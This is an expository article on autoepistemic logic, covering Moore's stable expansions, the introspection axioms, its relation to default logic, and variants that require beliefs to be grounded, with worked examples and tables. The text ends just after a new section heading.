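# Autoepistemic logic and formal models of an agent that knows its own ignorance

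## Reasoning from what one does not know

Autoepistemic logic is a formal logic for a reasoner that draws conclusions both from what it believes and from what it finds it does not believe. It is a branch of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, and grew out of work in artificial intelligence around 1980 on how a machine could reason sensibly from incomplete information. Robert Moore of SRI International, a research institute in California, named the logic and first stated it in full. *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (Moore, 1985) presents the logic as a model of how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs.

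The field's standard example appears in the paper, which Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985) reprinted in full in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*. Moore believes that he has no older brother. He believes he would know about an older brother if he had one, and since he knows of none, he concludes that there is none. He is not relying on something a parent told him or on an inference from other evidence.

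In symbols, let b stand for "I have an older brother", and let Kb stand for "I believe that b". The arrow → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Moore's premise is then

b → Kb

and he has no evidence for b. Since nothing he accepts supports b, he does not believe it. Looking over his own beliefs he notices this, and adds ¬Kb to them. From b → Kb and ¬Kb, ordinary logic gives ¬b.

The middle step is unusual. Ordinary logic does not yield ¬Kb from b → Kb, and Moore relies instead on a fact about himself, that b is not among his beliefs. The conclusion also depends on b → Kb, which is a completeness premise, an assumption that the reasoner would know a certain thing if it were true. Moore presumably has no such premise about a stranger's family, so the same lack of information would leave the question open in that case.

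### Belief as a set of open possibilities

The K operator, placed before a sentence, means that the agent believes that sentence. (Moore wrote L, and others write B.) The result is also a sentence, so K can be applied again. KKp means "the agent believes that it believes p", and K¬Kp means "the agent believes that it does not believe p". A sentence without K, such as b, is an objective sentence, which is only about the world. K¬p means that the agent believes p is false, while ¬Kp means only that the agent does not believe p, which is also true when it has no opinion about p.

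Logicians usually interpret K using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example in which Zoe cannot see into a yard that may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. The hen, if there is one, always clucks, and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen. She believes there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one. She believes neither that there is a dog nor that there is no dog, because only one of those worlds contains a dog.

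The worlds that remain open make up the agent's possible-world set, and Kp is true exactly when p is true in every world in that set. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011) point out in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that when an agent learns something about the world, it rules out worlds and gains objective beliefs, but it may lose beliefs about its own ignorance. If Zoe climbs the fence and sees no dog, she comes to believe that there is no dog, and she can no longer correctly believe that she has no opinion about the dog.

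In terms of possible worlds, the agent in the older-brother argument starts by considering two worlds possible, one in which b is true and one in which it is false. Kb is then false, since b is false in one of them. The world where b is true therefore violates the premise b → Kb, and the agent rules it out. Only the world without an older brother remains. Kb is still false there, and the premise holds because b is false, so the agent keeps this world.

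### The axioms of introspection

Systems of epistemic logic differ in the principles they impose on the operator K. Five of these principles matter here, one of which is also conventionally called K.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Systems that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | An agent that believes p, and believes that p implies q, believes q | K45, KD45, S5 |
| D | Kp → ¬K¬p | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation | KD45, S5 |
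| 4 | Kp → KKp | Positive introspection: an agent that believes p believes that it does | K45, KD45, S5 |
| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Negative introspection: an agent that does not believe p believes that it does not | K45, KD45, S5 |
| T | Kp → p | What the agent believes is true | S5 |

K45 and KD45 are named after their axioms. The name S5 is older, and that logic is usually defined by K, T and 5, from which D and 4 follow.

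K45, KD45 and S5 differ in which sets of possible worlds they allow. Whether Kp is true depends on the whole set, so it has the same truth value in every world of the set, which is why both introspection axioms hold. Any set satisfies K45, even the empty set, which represents an agent with contradictory beliefs. No world fits all of those beliefs, so every sentence is trivially true in every world of the set. KD45 requires the set to contain at least one world. S5 requires it to contain the actual world, so everything the agent believes is true.

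Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, reported a growing consensus that KD45 was the right system for belief, and S5 for knowledge if one takes knowledge to be true belief. Many authors on autoepistemic logic use "know" and "believe" interchangeably, which is usually harmless, but the difference matters when a belief may be false. Someone who wrongly believes p also believes that they know p, so they cannot notice that they do not know it. Moore concluded that agents can reflect directly only on what they do not believe, so he made his logic one of belief, without axiom T. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter had opened a survey, *On Reasoning by Default*, with lines by the psychiatrist R. D. Laing about the same problem: "If I don't know I don't know / I think I know".

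All of this describes an idealised agent. Under axiom K and the rule that the agent believes every logical truth, it believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, however remote. Reichgelt lists this "logical omniscience" as the main philosophical problem of the field. Moore and colleagues openly accept that the logic assumes unlimited time and memory, and they offer it as the standard towards which a real reasoner's behaviour ought to converge as its resources grow. Negative introspection is also open to dispute, even for belief, because an agent that has never considered p may have no belief about whether it believes p.

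### Conclusions that a new premise removes

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Mott explains why it has to be in *Default non-monotonic logic*. A conclusion follows deductively when there is no possible case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false, and adding premises cannot create such a case. Everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird assume that Tweety can fly, and they take it back when they learn that Tweety is a penguin.

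The older-brother argument is also nonmonotonic. If Moore found a birth certificate and accepted b, he would no longer conclude ¬b, even though he had only added a premise.

Classical logic handles general rules with exceptions badly. Reiter pointed out that "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict one another (strictly, only if a penguin exists). One can restrict the first sentence to birds other than penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on. But then one must prove that Tweety is none of these before concluding that Tweety flies, and usually one knows only that Tweety is a bird.

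Two proposals from the late 1970s, both published as journal articles in 1980, offered nearly the same solution. McDermott and Doyle (1978), in *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, studied logics in which new axioms can invalidate old theorems. They added an operator M, read as "it is consistent to assume that", and a rule for deriving Mp whenever one cannot derive ¬p. The sentence about birds becomes "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that x can fly, then x can fly". Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated the conclusions of such reasoning as beliefs that later observations may overturn. He wrote the principle about birds as a special rule of inference with the same content, "if x is a bird, and nothing implies that x cannot fly, infer that x can fly".

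The two formats differ slightly in use. McDermott and Doyle's principle is a sentence of the language, so a reasoner can argue for it or derive it from something else, which Moore and colleagues count as an advantage. But both formats begin by replacing "most birds can fly" with a statement about what the reasoner has no information against, a step that is easy to miss.

### Most birds fly, or I would know

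Moore argued that these are different statements, and that reasoning from each is nonmonotonic for a different reason. McDermott and Doyle's Mp amounts to ¬K¬p, "I do not believe that p is false". For Tweety, their principle then becomes "if Tweety is a bird, and I do not believe that Tweety cannot fly, then Tweety can fly". This is logically equivalent to "if Tweety is a bird that cannot fly, then I believe that Tweety cannot fly". That is a completeness premise, with the same form as b → Kb, and not a claim about how many birds fly.

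Suppose that Tweety has a broken wing, and that two people who have not heard about it each conclude that Tweety can fly. Anna reasons from a default, a statement about what holds for most things of a kind. Her premises are that most birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird. Ben reasons from the autoepistemic statement that if Tweety could not fly, he would know it. He also believes that Tweety is a bird, and he does not believe that Tweety cannot fly.

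Both are wrong, but Anna's premises are all true. Ninety-five birds in a hundred may well fly, with Tweety among the other five. Her premises gave her good reason for the conclusion but did not guarantee it. Ben's argument is deductively valid, so his false conclusion means that one of his premises is false, namely that he would know if Tweety could not fly. Denecker and colleagues note that a single flightless bird that the reasoner has no evidence about is enough to falsify the autoepistemic statement, while the default stays true. Conversely, if hardly any birds fly but an expert has a complete list of those that do not, "most birds fly" is false and "I would know" is true.

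When Anna and Ben learn about the wing, Anna withdraws her conclusion but keeps both of her premises. Her reasoning is defeasible, and people who reason this way "reserve the right to retract" their conclusions (*Non-monotonic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). Ben has to admit that he was wrong to think he would have known. Yet he can still truthfully say "If Tweety could not fly, I would know it", because he now does know. Moore compares K to "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who speaks and when. K always refers to the reasoner's current beliefs, so a new premise changes what every sentence containing K is about. In Moore's terms, autoepistemic reasoning is nonmonotonic because it is indexical, while default reasoning is nonmonotonic because it is defeasible.

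Some cases mix autoepistemic and default reasoning. For example, someone may believe that they know about most of the birds that cannot fly. Inferences from this belief are defeasible, but only because the word "most" introduces a default.

McDermott and Doyle said in their informal remarks that they did not mean nonmonotonic inference to be valid inference, so a conclusion that turned out false would be no objection. Moore and colleagues reply that the formal semantics McDermott and Doyle supplied does make these inferences valid. If that semantics should not be taken at face value, it is unclear what the formulas mean. The reply seems right, but it shows a mismatch between McDermott and Doyle's logic and their description of it, not that the logic gives bad results for birds.

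Moore did not show that or mention Reiter. Denecker and colleagues did both a quarter of a century later, using familiar puzzles. In one, most Swedes are blond, most Japanese have black hair, and we know only that Boris is Swedish or Japanese. We can reasonably expect his hair to be blond or black. Reiter's two rules do not give this result, because the first applies only if we know that Boris is Swedish and the second only if we know that he is Japanese.

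The example of Richard Nixon raises the opposite problem. Nixon was both a Republican and a Quaker. Suppose that most Republicans are hawks, most Quakers are doves, and nobody is both a hawk and a dove. Reiter's logic then permits two rival sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a hawk and one in which he is a dove. But anyone who knows his party and religion can see in advance that at least one of the two rules must fail for him, so it would be more sensible to draw neither conclusion. Boris and Nixon are good evidence for Moore's distinction. The rules work correctly as claims about what the reasoner would know, and they give odd results only when they are used as claims about most Swedes or most Quakers.

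Setting defaults aside makes the subject simpler, but it leaves a difficulty that Moore saw. In classical logic one can derive the consequences of some premises step by step, and whatever one has derived stays derived. A reasoner who argues from its own ignorance cannot safely work this way, because some of its conclusions depend on what it does not believe, and what it does not believe depends on all the conclusions it will end up drawing. An inference from ¬Kp made early fails if p is derived later. The theory therefore has to describe the finished body of beliefs all at once, and there is more than one plausible way to do so. Moore proposed that the beliefs of an ideal reasoner form what he called a stable expansion of its premises. Others have thought that this definition allows too much, or that it leaves out something the reasoner ought to be able to say.

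Israel (1980), in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic*, had complained that non-monotonic logic confused questions about proof with questions about knowledge. By shifting the focus from what a system can derive to what an agent believes, Moore at least made the second kind of question explicit, namely what a reasoner should believe about the world and about itself, given some premises.

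## Moore's view: an ideal reasoner's beliefs form a stable expansion

Moore asked which complete set of beliefs an ideally rational and fully introspective agent would adopt on the basis of its premises.

Judging such a set requires knowing when its sentences are true. The truth of an objective sentence depends only on the world. Kp is true exactly when the agent believes p, even if p is false or the agent has no reason to believe it. The world and the agent's beliefs together determine the truth value of every sentence in the language.

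Moore and colleagues require the agent's beliefs to be sound relative to the premises and complete. The beliefs are sound if they are all true whenever the premises are true of this agent and its world. They are complete if they include every sentence that has to be true when all the agent's beliefs are true. Both requirements are equivalent to simple conditions on which sentences the belief set contains.

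### Stable sets

The conditions for completeness come from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had replied to McDermott at a conference in March 1980 and wrote up his comments that year. His note circulated privately until a revised version appeared in 1993, according to the bibliography of Koutras and Zikos (2010), in *Stable Belief Sets Revisited*. A set of sentences T is stable if it meets three closure conditions:

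1. If a sentence follows from members of T by ordinary propositional logic, it is in T.
2. If p is in T, then Kp is in T.
3. If p is not in T, then ¬Kp is in T.

Condition 2 is positive introspection, and condition 3 is negative introspection, which the older-brother argument uses in its middle step. Stalnaker chose the word "stable" because an ideally rational agent with these beliefs can draw no further conclusions. Moore and colleagues prove that a set of beliefs is complete exactly when it is stable.

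If the stable set T is consistent, the agent is also never wrong about its own beliefs. If Kp were in T but p were not, condition 3 would put ¬Kp in T as well, making T inconsistent. A stable set also contains every sentence of the form Kp → p, which follows from p if the agent believes p and from ¬Kp if it does not. So for every sentence p, an ideal reasoner believes that p is true if it believes p, even though Moore left the modal axiom T, which states this principle, out of the logic.

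The objective sentences in a stable set determine all the others. Take the sentence p ∨ Kq, where ∨ means "or". If q is in the set, then so is Kq, and p ∨ Kq follows. If q is not in the set, then ¬Kq is, and p ∨ Kq is in the set exactly when p is. So whether the set contains p ∨ Kq depends only on whether it contains p and q. Any sentence, however deeply its K operators are nested, breaks down into pieces of this kind.

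Marek, in *Stable Theories in Autoepistemic Logic*, turned this result into a construction. He starts with a set of objective sentences, adds Kp for each sentence p in the set and ¬Kp for each objective sentence p outside it, and draws the logical consequences. He then does the same for sentences with one level of K, then two, and so on. He proved that any consistent set of objective sentences that contains all its objective consequences is the objective part of exactly one stable set. If the only letter in the language is p, there are therefore three consistent stable sets: one in which the agent believes p, one in which it believes ¬p, and one in which it has no opinion. With two letters there are fifteen.

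Marek also notes that no consistent stable set contains another, since an agent that gains an objective belief always loses a belief about its own ignorance. One can therefore judge which of two agents believes more only by comparing their objective beliefs.

### From premises to expansions

Stability does not connect the agent's beliefs to its premises. An agent with no information about Tweety could have a stable set of beliefs in which Tweety is a penguin. Moore therefore adds that every belief must follow from the premises together with true reports of what the agent does and does not believe. If A is the set of premises, T must satisfy

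T = Cn(A ∪ {Kp : p ∈ T} ∪ {¬Kp : p ∉ T})

Here ∪ joins sets, ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". Cn stands for everything that follows by ordinary propositional logic, which treats each K-sentence as a single letter. The right-hand side is therefore everything that follows from the premises together with Kp for each sentence p the agent believes and ¬Kp for each p it does not believe. If this set is T itself, T is a stable expansion of A.

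Moore and colleagues prove that a set is sound relative to A exactly when everything in it follows from A and these reports. They call such a set "grounded" in A, though others use that word for a stricter requirement. The stable expansions are therefore exactly the sets of beliefs that contain the premises and are sound and complete.

McDermott and Doyle's 1980 logic has almost the same equation, but without the reports {Kp : p ∈ T}. Moore and colleagues describe its agents as "omniscient as to what they do not believe", but say they may know nothing about what they do believe. An agent in that logic can consistently accept both p and ¬Kp, as in "it is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". In Moore's logic, an agent that accepts p also accepts Kp, so the premises p and ¬Kp have no consistent expansion.

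We can use the equation to check a finished set of beliefs, but it gives no method for finding one, and T is infinite. In his first paper, Moore could give only an informal argument that certain premises have two expansions.

### The same condition in possible worlds

To get finite models, Moore described belief using possible worlds in *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic* (1984). He showed that the stable sets are exactly the sets obtained by choosing some possible worlds and collecting every sentence true in all of them. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses found the same result independently, as did Melvin Fitting. One can therefore replace the infinite set T with a set of possible worlds B, which is finite if the language has finitely many propositional letters.

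In these terms, as Denecker and colleagues write it, B is an expansion of the premises A when

B = {w : every premise in A is true in w, with K read off B}

A set of worlds B is an expansion if it contains exactly the worlds in which the premises are true. When the premises are evaluated in any world, inside or outside B, Kp counts as true if p is true in every world in B. If B is not an expansion, the agent has ruled out a world that its premises allow, by omitting it from B, or left open a world that they exclude, by including it.

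*Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* links the two definitions with the theorem that the consistent stable expansions are those that come from non-empty sets B passing this test.

### Guess and check

Two letters give four worlds and sixteen possible sets B, and three letters give 256. Fortunately there is no need to try them all. The premises depend on B only through the K-sentences that occur in them, so one can guess the truth values of those sentences and see whether the guess holds up. Put in terms of worlds, the procedure in TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017), a set of lecture slides, is as follows:

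1. Guess whether each K-sentence in the premises is true or false.
2. Keep the worlds in which the premises are true under that guess.
3. Work out from the worlds kept whether each K-sentence really is true. If all the answers match the guess, these worlds form an expansion. If not, discard the guess.

One repeats this for every possible guess. Thomas and Vollmer (2010), in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, credit Ilkka Niemelä with a proof that successful guesses and expansions correspond one-to-one. The method is slow for large sets of premises, because each additional K-sentence doubles the number of guesses.

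The table applies the procedure to five sets of premises.

| Premises | Guess | Worlds kept | What those worlds give | Expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b → Kb | Kb true | all | Kb false | no |
| b → Kb | Kb false | those where b is false | Kb false | yes |
| ¬Kp → q | Kp true | all | Kp false | no |
| ¬Kp → q | Kp false | those where q is true | Kp false | yes |
| ¬Kp → q, ¬Kq → p | Kp true, Kq true | all | Kp false, Kq false | no |
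| ¬Kp → q, ¬Kq → p | Kp true, Kq false | those where p is true | Kp true, Kq false | yes |
| ¬Kp → q, ¬Kq → p | Kp false, Kq true | those where q is true | Kp false, Kq true | yes |
| ¬Kp → q, ¬Kq → p | Kp false, Kq false | the one where p and q are both true | Kp true, Kq true | no |
| ¬Kp → p | Kp true | all | Kp false | no |
| ¬Kp → p | Kp false | those where p is true | Kp true | no |
| Kp → p | Kp true | those where p is true | Kp true | yes |
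| Kp → p | Kp false | all | Kp false | yes |

The older-brother premise, **b → Kb**, has only one expansion, which contains ¬b. The agent cannot start by believing b, because b → Kb would then be true whether or not b is true, and so would give no support to b.

If b is added to the premises, guessing that Kb is true leaves only worlds where b is true, so the guess is right. Guessing that Kb is false leaves no world that satisfies both premises. Kb counts as true in an empty set of worlds, so that guess is wrong. The only expansion now contains b, and ¬b no longer follows.

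Suppose an agent accepts ¬Kp → q, where p means "the meeting has moved" and q means "the meeting is in the usual room". The agent has no evidence for p, so it does not believe p, and it concludes q. It has no opinion on whether p is true. If it learns p, it no longer has any reason to believe q.

If an agent's premises are ¬Kp → q and ¬Kq → p, and it does not believe q, it concludes p. Nothing then supports q, so the agent continues not to believe it. The same reasoning with the letters exchanged leads to q without p. Moore shows that the agent cannot believe both by considering a world in which p and q are both false. If the agent believes both, ¬Kp and ¬Kq are false, so both premises are true in that world, and the agent has no reason to rule it out.

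**¬Kp → p.** If the agent does not believe p, the premise implies p. If it does believe p, the premise no longer supports p. The premise therefore has no expansion. Denecker and colleagues compare it to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

If the only premise is Kp → p, an agent with no opinion on p satisfies the definition, but so does one that believes p only because it believes it. Denecker and colleagues compare this case to the "truth-teller", the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently call either true or false.

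A belief without evidence can pass the test for soundness, because soundness only requires the agent's beliefs to be true if its premises are. For an agent that believes p, Kp is true, so the premise Kp → p can be true only if p is. If p is false, the premise is false too, but only because the agent believes p. The premise would have been true if the agent had not believed p. Soundness therefore does not rule out a belief that makes one of the agent's own premises false.

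The problem is worse in an example from TU Dresden, which adds the premise ¬K¬Kp, "I do not believe that I do not believe p". An agent with no opinion on p does believe ¬Kp, so the premise rules out the open-minded expansion, and the only consistent expansion left contains p. A premise about the agent's own beliefs has therefore forced the agent to believe something about the world. Most repairs to Moore's definition are meant to exclude self-supporting beliefs of this kind.

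### No expansion, or more than one

When premises have exactly one expansion, one can treat its members as the theorems that follow from them. The other cases need some interpretation.

Premises can be consistent and still have no expansion. For example, ¬Kp → p is true of anyone who believes p, and adding p as a premise produces an expansion, but ¬Kp → p cannot support a stable set of beliefs by itself. The pair p and p → Kq also has no expansion. Suppose an agent accepts "it is raining" and "if it is raining, I believe that the match is off". It follows that the agent believes the match is off, but the premises give no reason to think that it is off.

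McDermott and Doyle considered it a defect of their own logic that premises equivalent to this pair had no consistent set of conclusions. Moore and colleagues disagree, because an ideally rational agent could not base its beliefs on such premises. This seems right, since the premises imply that the agent holds a belief they do not justify, and it is reasonable for the logic to rule them out.

If there are several expansions, each is a set of beliefs that the agent could rationally hold, and the logic has no rule for choosing between them. An observer who knows the agent's premises, and knows that it is ideally rational, can be sure only that it believes whatever is in every expansion. With ¬Kp → q and ¬Kq → p, the observer can tell that the agent believes p ∨ q, but not whether it believes p or q. Thomas and Vollmer give an example that amounts to adding a third premise, K(p ∨ q) → z. Both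 expansions then contain z, so the observer can conclude that the agent believes it.

McDermott and Doyle took the observer's point of view when they defined the theorems of their logic as the sentences that all acceptable sets share. But the shared sentences are not always a set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner could have. In the example, neither p nor ¬Kp is in both expansions. An agent that believed only the shared sentences would not believe p and would not know that it doesn't, which violates condition 3.

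### Premises in layers

The trouble in these examples comes from circularity, since whether the agent believes p depends on a premise that refers, directly or indirectly, to whether it believes p. Gelfond showed in *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* that premises without such circularity have exactly one expansion.

He considers premises of the form "if S, then V". S is a list of conditions, each of which is a letter, a negated letter, or a sentence Kf or ¬Kf where f is objective. V is one letter or several joined by "or". It can also be empty, in which case the premise only says that the conditions in S are not all true. The premises are stratified if one can sort them into layers, numbered from 0 upwards, that obey these rules:

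- Layer 0 contains no K-sentences.
- Premises with an empty conclusion occur only in layer 0.
- If a letter is in the conclusion of a premise in some layer, it does not occur in any lower layer, and it does not occur inside a K in that layer or any lower one.

The agent therefore settles whether it believes a sentence before it reaches any premise that depends on the answer. For example, suppose layer 1 contains ¬Kp → q and layer 2 contains ¬Kq → r. No premise has p as its conclusion, so the agent does not believe p, and layer 1 gives it q. When it reaches layer 2 it already believes q, so the premise there does not apply and the agent believes neither r nor ¬r. Gelfond builds the expansion layer by layer in this way and proves that it is the only one a consistent stratified set of premises has.

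Neither ¬Kp → p nor Kp → p is stratified, because in each premise p is both the conclusion and inside a K. The pair ¬Kp → q and ¬Kq → p is not stratified either, because each premise would have to be in a higher layer than the other.

Some premises that are not stratified also have exactly one expansion, including the older-brother premise, b → Kb. In Gelfond's format, this premise becomes a rule with conditions b and ¬Kb and an empty conclusion. The rule cannot go in layer 0 because it contains a K, and it cannot go in any other layer because its conclusion is empty. His theorem therefore does not cover the standard example of autoepistemic reasoning, at least when the example is written this way.

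The theorem covers a good deal of ordinary programming. The language Prolog treats "not p" as true when it fails to prove p. Gelfond replaced each "not p" with ¬Kp and showed that, for stratified programs, Prolog's way of defining answers agrees with the single expansion. He recommended that designers of knowledge-based systems keep to stratified premises, much as programmers keep to standard data structures.

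### The connection with KD45

Moore's equation uses only propositional logic, with no axioms for the operator K. Moore and colleagues show that adding axioms K, 4 and 5 to the premises leaves the expansions unchanged, because these axioms only restate the three stability conditions.

Axiom T, by contrast, changes what an agent can justify believing when it is added as a premise. An ideal reasoner already believes every sentence of the form Kp → p, but taking Kp → p as a premise can justify believing p, as the table shows. An agent that took all such sentences as premises could justify any belief at all. McDermott ran into this problem in 1982, when he rebuilt his logic on standard modal systems. In the new logic, the agent's beliefs are whatever follows, in the chosen system, from its premises and ¬Kp for each p it does not believe. The version based on S5, which includes T, turned out to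 be ordinary monotonic S5. As Moore and colleagues explain, if an agent assumes that it is infallible, an observer can conclude nothing about what the agent does not believe.

They suggested keeping the introspection axioms and dropping T. In 1990 Grigori Shvarts proved that McDermott's scheme then gives Moore's logic. Thomas and Vollmer describe this as the nonmonotonic logic based on KD45. Others say K45, and *Autoepistemic logic (AEL)* (2002) names it as the strongest modal logic one can use to define expansions. The difference affects only agents with contradictory beliefs.

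This result is surprising at first, because McDermott's scheme does not supply the reports Kp that Moore's equation includes. However, axiom 5 lets the agent derive them. Suppose that an agent with consistent beliefs believes p. It then does not believe ¬Kp, so ¬K¬Kp is one of the reports that McDermott allows. By axiom 5, ¬Kp implies K¬Kp, so by contraposition ¬K¬Kp implies Kp. The agent can therefore derive Kp without first deriving p. If Kp → p is among its premises, it can then derive p, so its belief in p again supports itself.

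## The view that every belief must be grounded in the premises

Under Moore's definition, an agent whose only premise is Kp → p may believe p simply because it believes p. For example, let p be "the bridge is safe". The agent has no evidence about the bridge and accepts only that the bridge is safe if the agent believes it is. One of the agent's two stable expansions still contains the belief that the bridge is safe.

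Several logicians who accept most of Moore's framework think that assuming Kp and then deriving p from it should not count as reasoning from premises. In *Modal logic for default reasoning*, Marek and Truszczyński argue that the agent should derive p without relying on Kp and only then conclude that it believes p. This requirement is called groundedness.

Moore's equation admits an ungrounded belief because it includes reports of the agent's beliefs, as well as of its ignorance, among the assumptions the agent reasons from. The agent needs the reports of ignorance, since a premise such as ¬Kp → q does not itself yield ¬Kp. It does not need the reports of belief, because once it has derived p without assuming Kp, it can obtain Kp by introspection. The obvious repair is to keep the reports of ignorance and require the agent to derive the reports of belief, but different ways of doing this give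 different results.

### Grades of groundedness

Kurt Konolige wanted to connect Moore's logic with Reiter's. In *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic* (1988), he distinguished stricter grades of expansion from Moore's, which he considered only weakly grounded.

An expansion is **moderately grounded** if no other stable set containing the premises has a smaller set of objective beliefs. The expansion in which the agent believes the bridge is safe fails this test, because an agent with no opinion satisfies the same premise and has fewer objective beliefs.

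**Strong groundedness** applies to premises of the form "if the agent believes these things and does not believe those, then r". To test a finished set of beliefs, one discards every premise whose conditions that set does not meet. The agent must then be able to derive all its beliefs from the remaining premises and its reports of ignorance, using a condition Kp only after deriving p.

Marek and Truszczyński proposed their own grade of groundedness, the **iterative expansion**, which keeps all the premises. The agent starts from the premises and its reports of ignorance and draws the ordinary logical consequences. It adds Kp for each p it has derived, draws the consequences again, and so on. If the resulting beliefs are exactly those that its reports of ignorance presupposed, they form an iterative expansion.

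Three small sets of premises distinguish the four grades. For each set, the question is whether the agent may believe, among objective sentences, only p and its consequences.

| Premises | Weak (Moore) | Moderate | Iterative | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kp → p | yes | no | no | no |
| Kp → p, ¬Kp → q | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kp → p, ¬Kp → p | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the premises are Kp → p and ¬Kp → q, moderate groundedness permits the self-supporting belief in p, which it rules out when Kp → p is the only premise. An agent that gives up p must believe q, so neither set of beliefs is smaller than the other, and both are moderately grounded. But the added premise gives p no support. Comparing sizes excludes only unnecessary beliefs, and p is unsupported but not unnecessary in this sense.

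The premises Kp → p and ¬Kp → p are together equivalent to p in propositional logic, because p follows whether or not the agent believes it. Under strong groundedness, however, they do not have the same effect as p. An agent that believes p has to discard ¬Kp → p, and Kp → p alone gives it no grounds for p. Marek and Truszczyński consider this a serious defect. They also object that strongly grounded expansions of the same premises can rest on different parts of them, although the agent presumably meant all its premises to count.

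Iterative expansions have a weakness too, which shows up when one K stands inside another. The premise ¬K¬Kp → p has an iterative expansion in which the agent believes p, although having no opinion would also do. The agent gets there by using the report "I do not believe that I do not believe p". Konolige explained in 1992 what is wrong with this. For an agent with perfect introspection, that report amounts to Kp, so the agent is assuming a belief after all. He therefore allowed it to assume only ignorance of objective sentences:

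T = everything derivable from A ∪ {¬Kp : p is objective and p ∉ T}

What is derivable depends on the rules of inference. Konolige worked out the weakest rules that always produce a stable set, and proved that any rules sound for stable sets give only minimal stable sets. The introspection axioms 4 and 5 can be added soundly, as can axiom K, and with all three the equation gives exactly the moderately grounded expansions. Axiom T is not sound in this sense, because it concerns how the agent's beliefs relate to the world. Konolige concluded that moderate groundedness suits an ideal agent best, because the agent assumes as little as possible about its own beliefs and reasons about them with every principle that perfect introspection makes valid.

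The trouble is that those principles are strong enough to support p in the table's middle case. Suppose the agent believes p and not q, so that ¬Kq is among its assumptions. It can argue as follows:

1. If I did not believe p, I would know that I did not (axiom 5).
2. I would then believe q, because I accept ¬Kp → q (axiom K).
3. I do not believe q, so I do believe p.
4. If I believe p, then p is true (the premise Kp → p). So p is true.

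Here the agent derives Kp before p, which is what Marek and Truszczyński objected to. Konolige thought the choice between his weakest and strongest rules made no practical difference, since their results could differ only when an odd premise of the form ¬Kp → p was paired with another premise leading to p. The argument above needs axiom 5 but no premise of that form, and Marek and Truszczyński had already published the example.

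One of Konolige's examples raises a similar doubt. An agent believes that the office copier is broken. It also believes that if it does not know that the repairman has arrived, the copier is fine. These premises imply that the agent believes the repairman has arrived, but they don't support the conclusion that he has, so they have no expansion. Konolige suggests giving the agent confidence in its own beliefs by adding "if I believe he has arrived, he has". The agent then concludes that the repairman is there. Konolige grants that one might not want every agent to reason this way, and it is hard to see why any agent should. A broken copier is poor evidence that the repairman has come, and the sensible reaction is to give up the premise linking the copier to what the agent knows about him. Of the grades in the table, only strong groundedness blocks the inference.

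### Reiter's rules as K-sentences

Reiter wrote a default as a rule with three parts: if the agent believes α, and β is consistent with everything it believes, infer γ. Konolige translated this into

Kα ∧ ¬K¬β → γ

where ∧ means "and". For Tweety, α is "Tweety is a bird", while β and γ are both "Tweety can fly". The translation is almost word for word, since "β is consistent" amounts to ¬K¬β.

Yet the two logics give different results. In *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński give the example of a rule by which an agent infers p if it believes p and q is consistent with its beliefs. The rule is useless, and in Reiter's logic an agent with no other information infers nothing from it. But its translation, Kp ∧ ¬K¬q → p, has two expansions, and the agent believes p in one of them. Konolige made the results match by counting only strongly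 grounded expansions, although he had to correct his definition of these a year later.

Marek and Truszczyński traced the mismatch to how the two conditions in a rule work. The condition "the agent believes p" holds if the agent has derived p so far, while "¬p is consistent with its beliefs" holds if p is missing from the finished set. Partway through a derivation, both conditions can fail. But the translation turns them into Kp and ¬Kp, one of which must be true, so the agent can argue by cases. They suggested writing the consistency condition as ¬KK¬β, so that the two no longer contradict each other, and proved that Reiter's sets of beliefs then correspond exactly to iterative expansions.

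This also weakens their objection to strong groundedness. The rules "if you have derived p, infer p" and "if p is not among your final beliefs, infer p" are not together equivalent to the rule "infer p", even though the corresponding K-sentences are together equivalent to p. If premises are really rules, it is reasonable for their wording to matter.

All these repairs change or restrict Moore's logic. Gottlob (1993) proved that no modular translation exists from Reiter's logic into Moore's original version. A modular translation turns each rule into K-sentences independently of the other rules and the accompanying facts.

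An example with two rules shows why, at least for translations that introduce no new letters. The rules are "if the agent believes a, infer b" and "if the agent believes b, infer a", and the language has no other letters. In Reiter's logic, an agent given the fact a comes to believe both a and b, and so does an agent given b. An agent given only a ∨ b believes neither, because neither rule applies.

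Suppose some K-sentences translated the two rules correctly whatever the facts. We can evaluate them from the point of view of an agent that believes both a and b. The agent's beliefs must form an expansion when the fact is a, so the K-sentences must be false in the world where only a is true. The beliefs must also form an expansion when the fact is b, so the K-sentences must be false in the world where only b is true. If the fact is instead a ∨ b, it excludes the world where both letters are false. Only the world where both are true remains, so believing both is again an expansion. Reiter's logic does not allow the agent to believe both when the fact is a ∨ b, so the translation fails.

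Gottlob also found a translation that works and takes polynomial time, but it is not modular, so someone who adds a fact to a body of rules may have to translate the rules again. The full version of the paper, *Translating Default Logic into Standard Autoepistemic Logic* (1995), has the same two results.

### Ruling out worlds only for a reason

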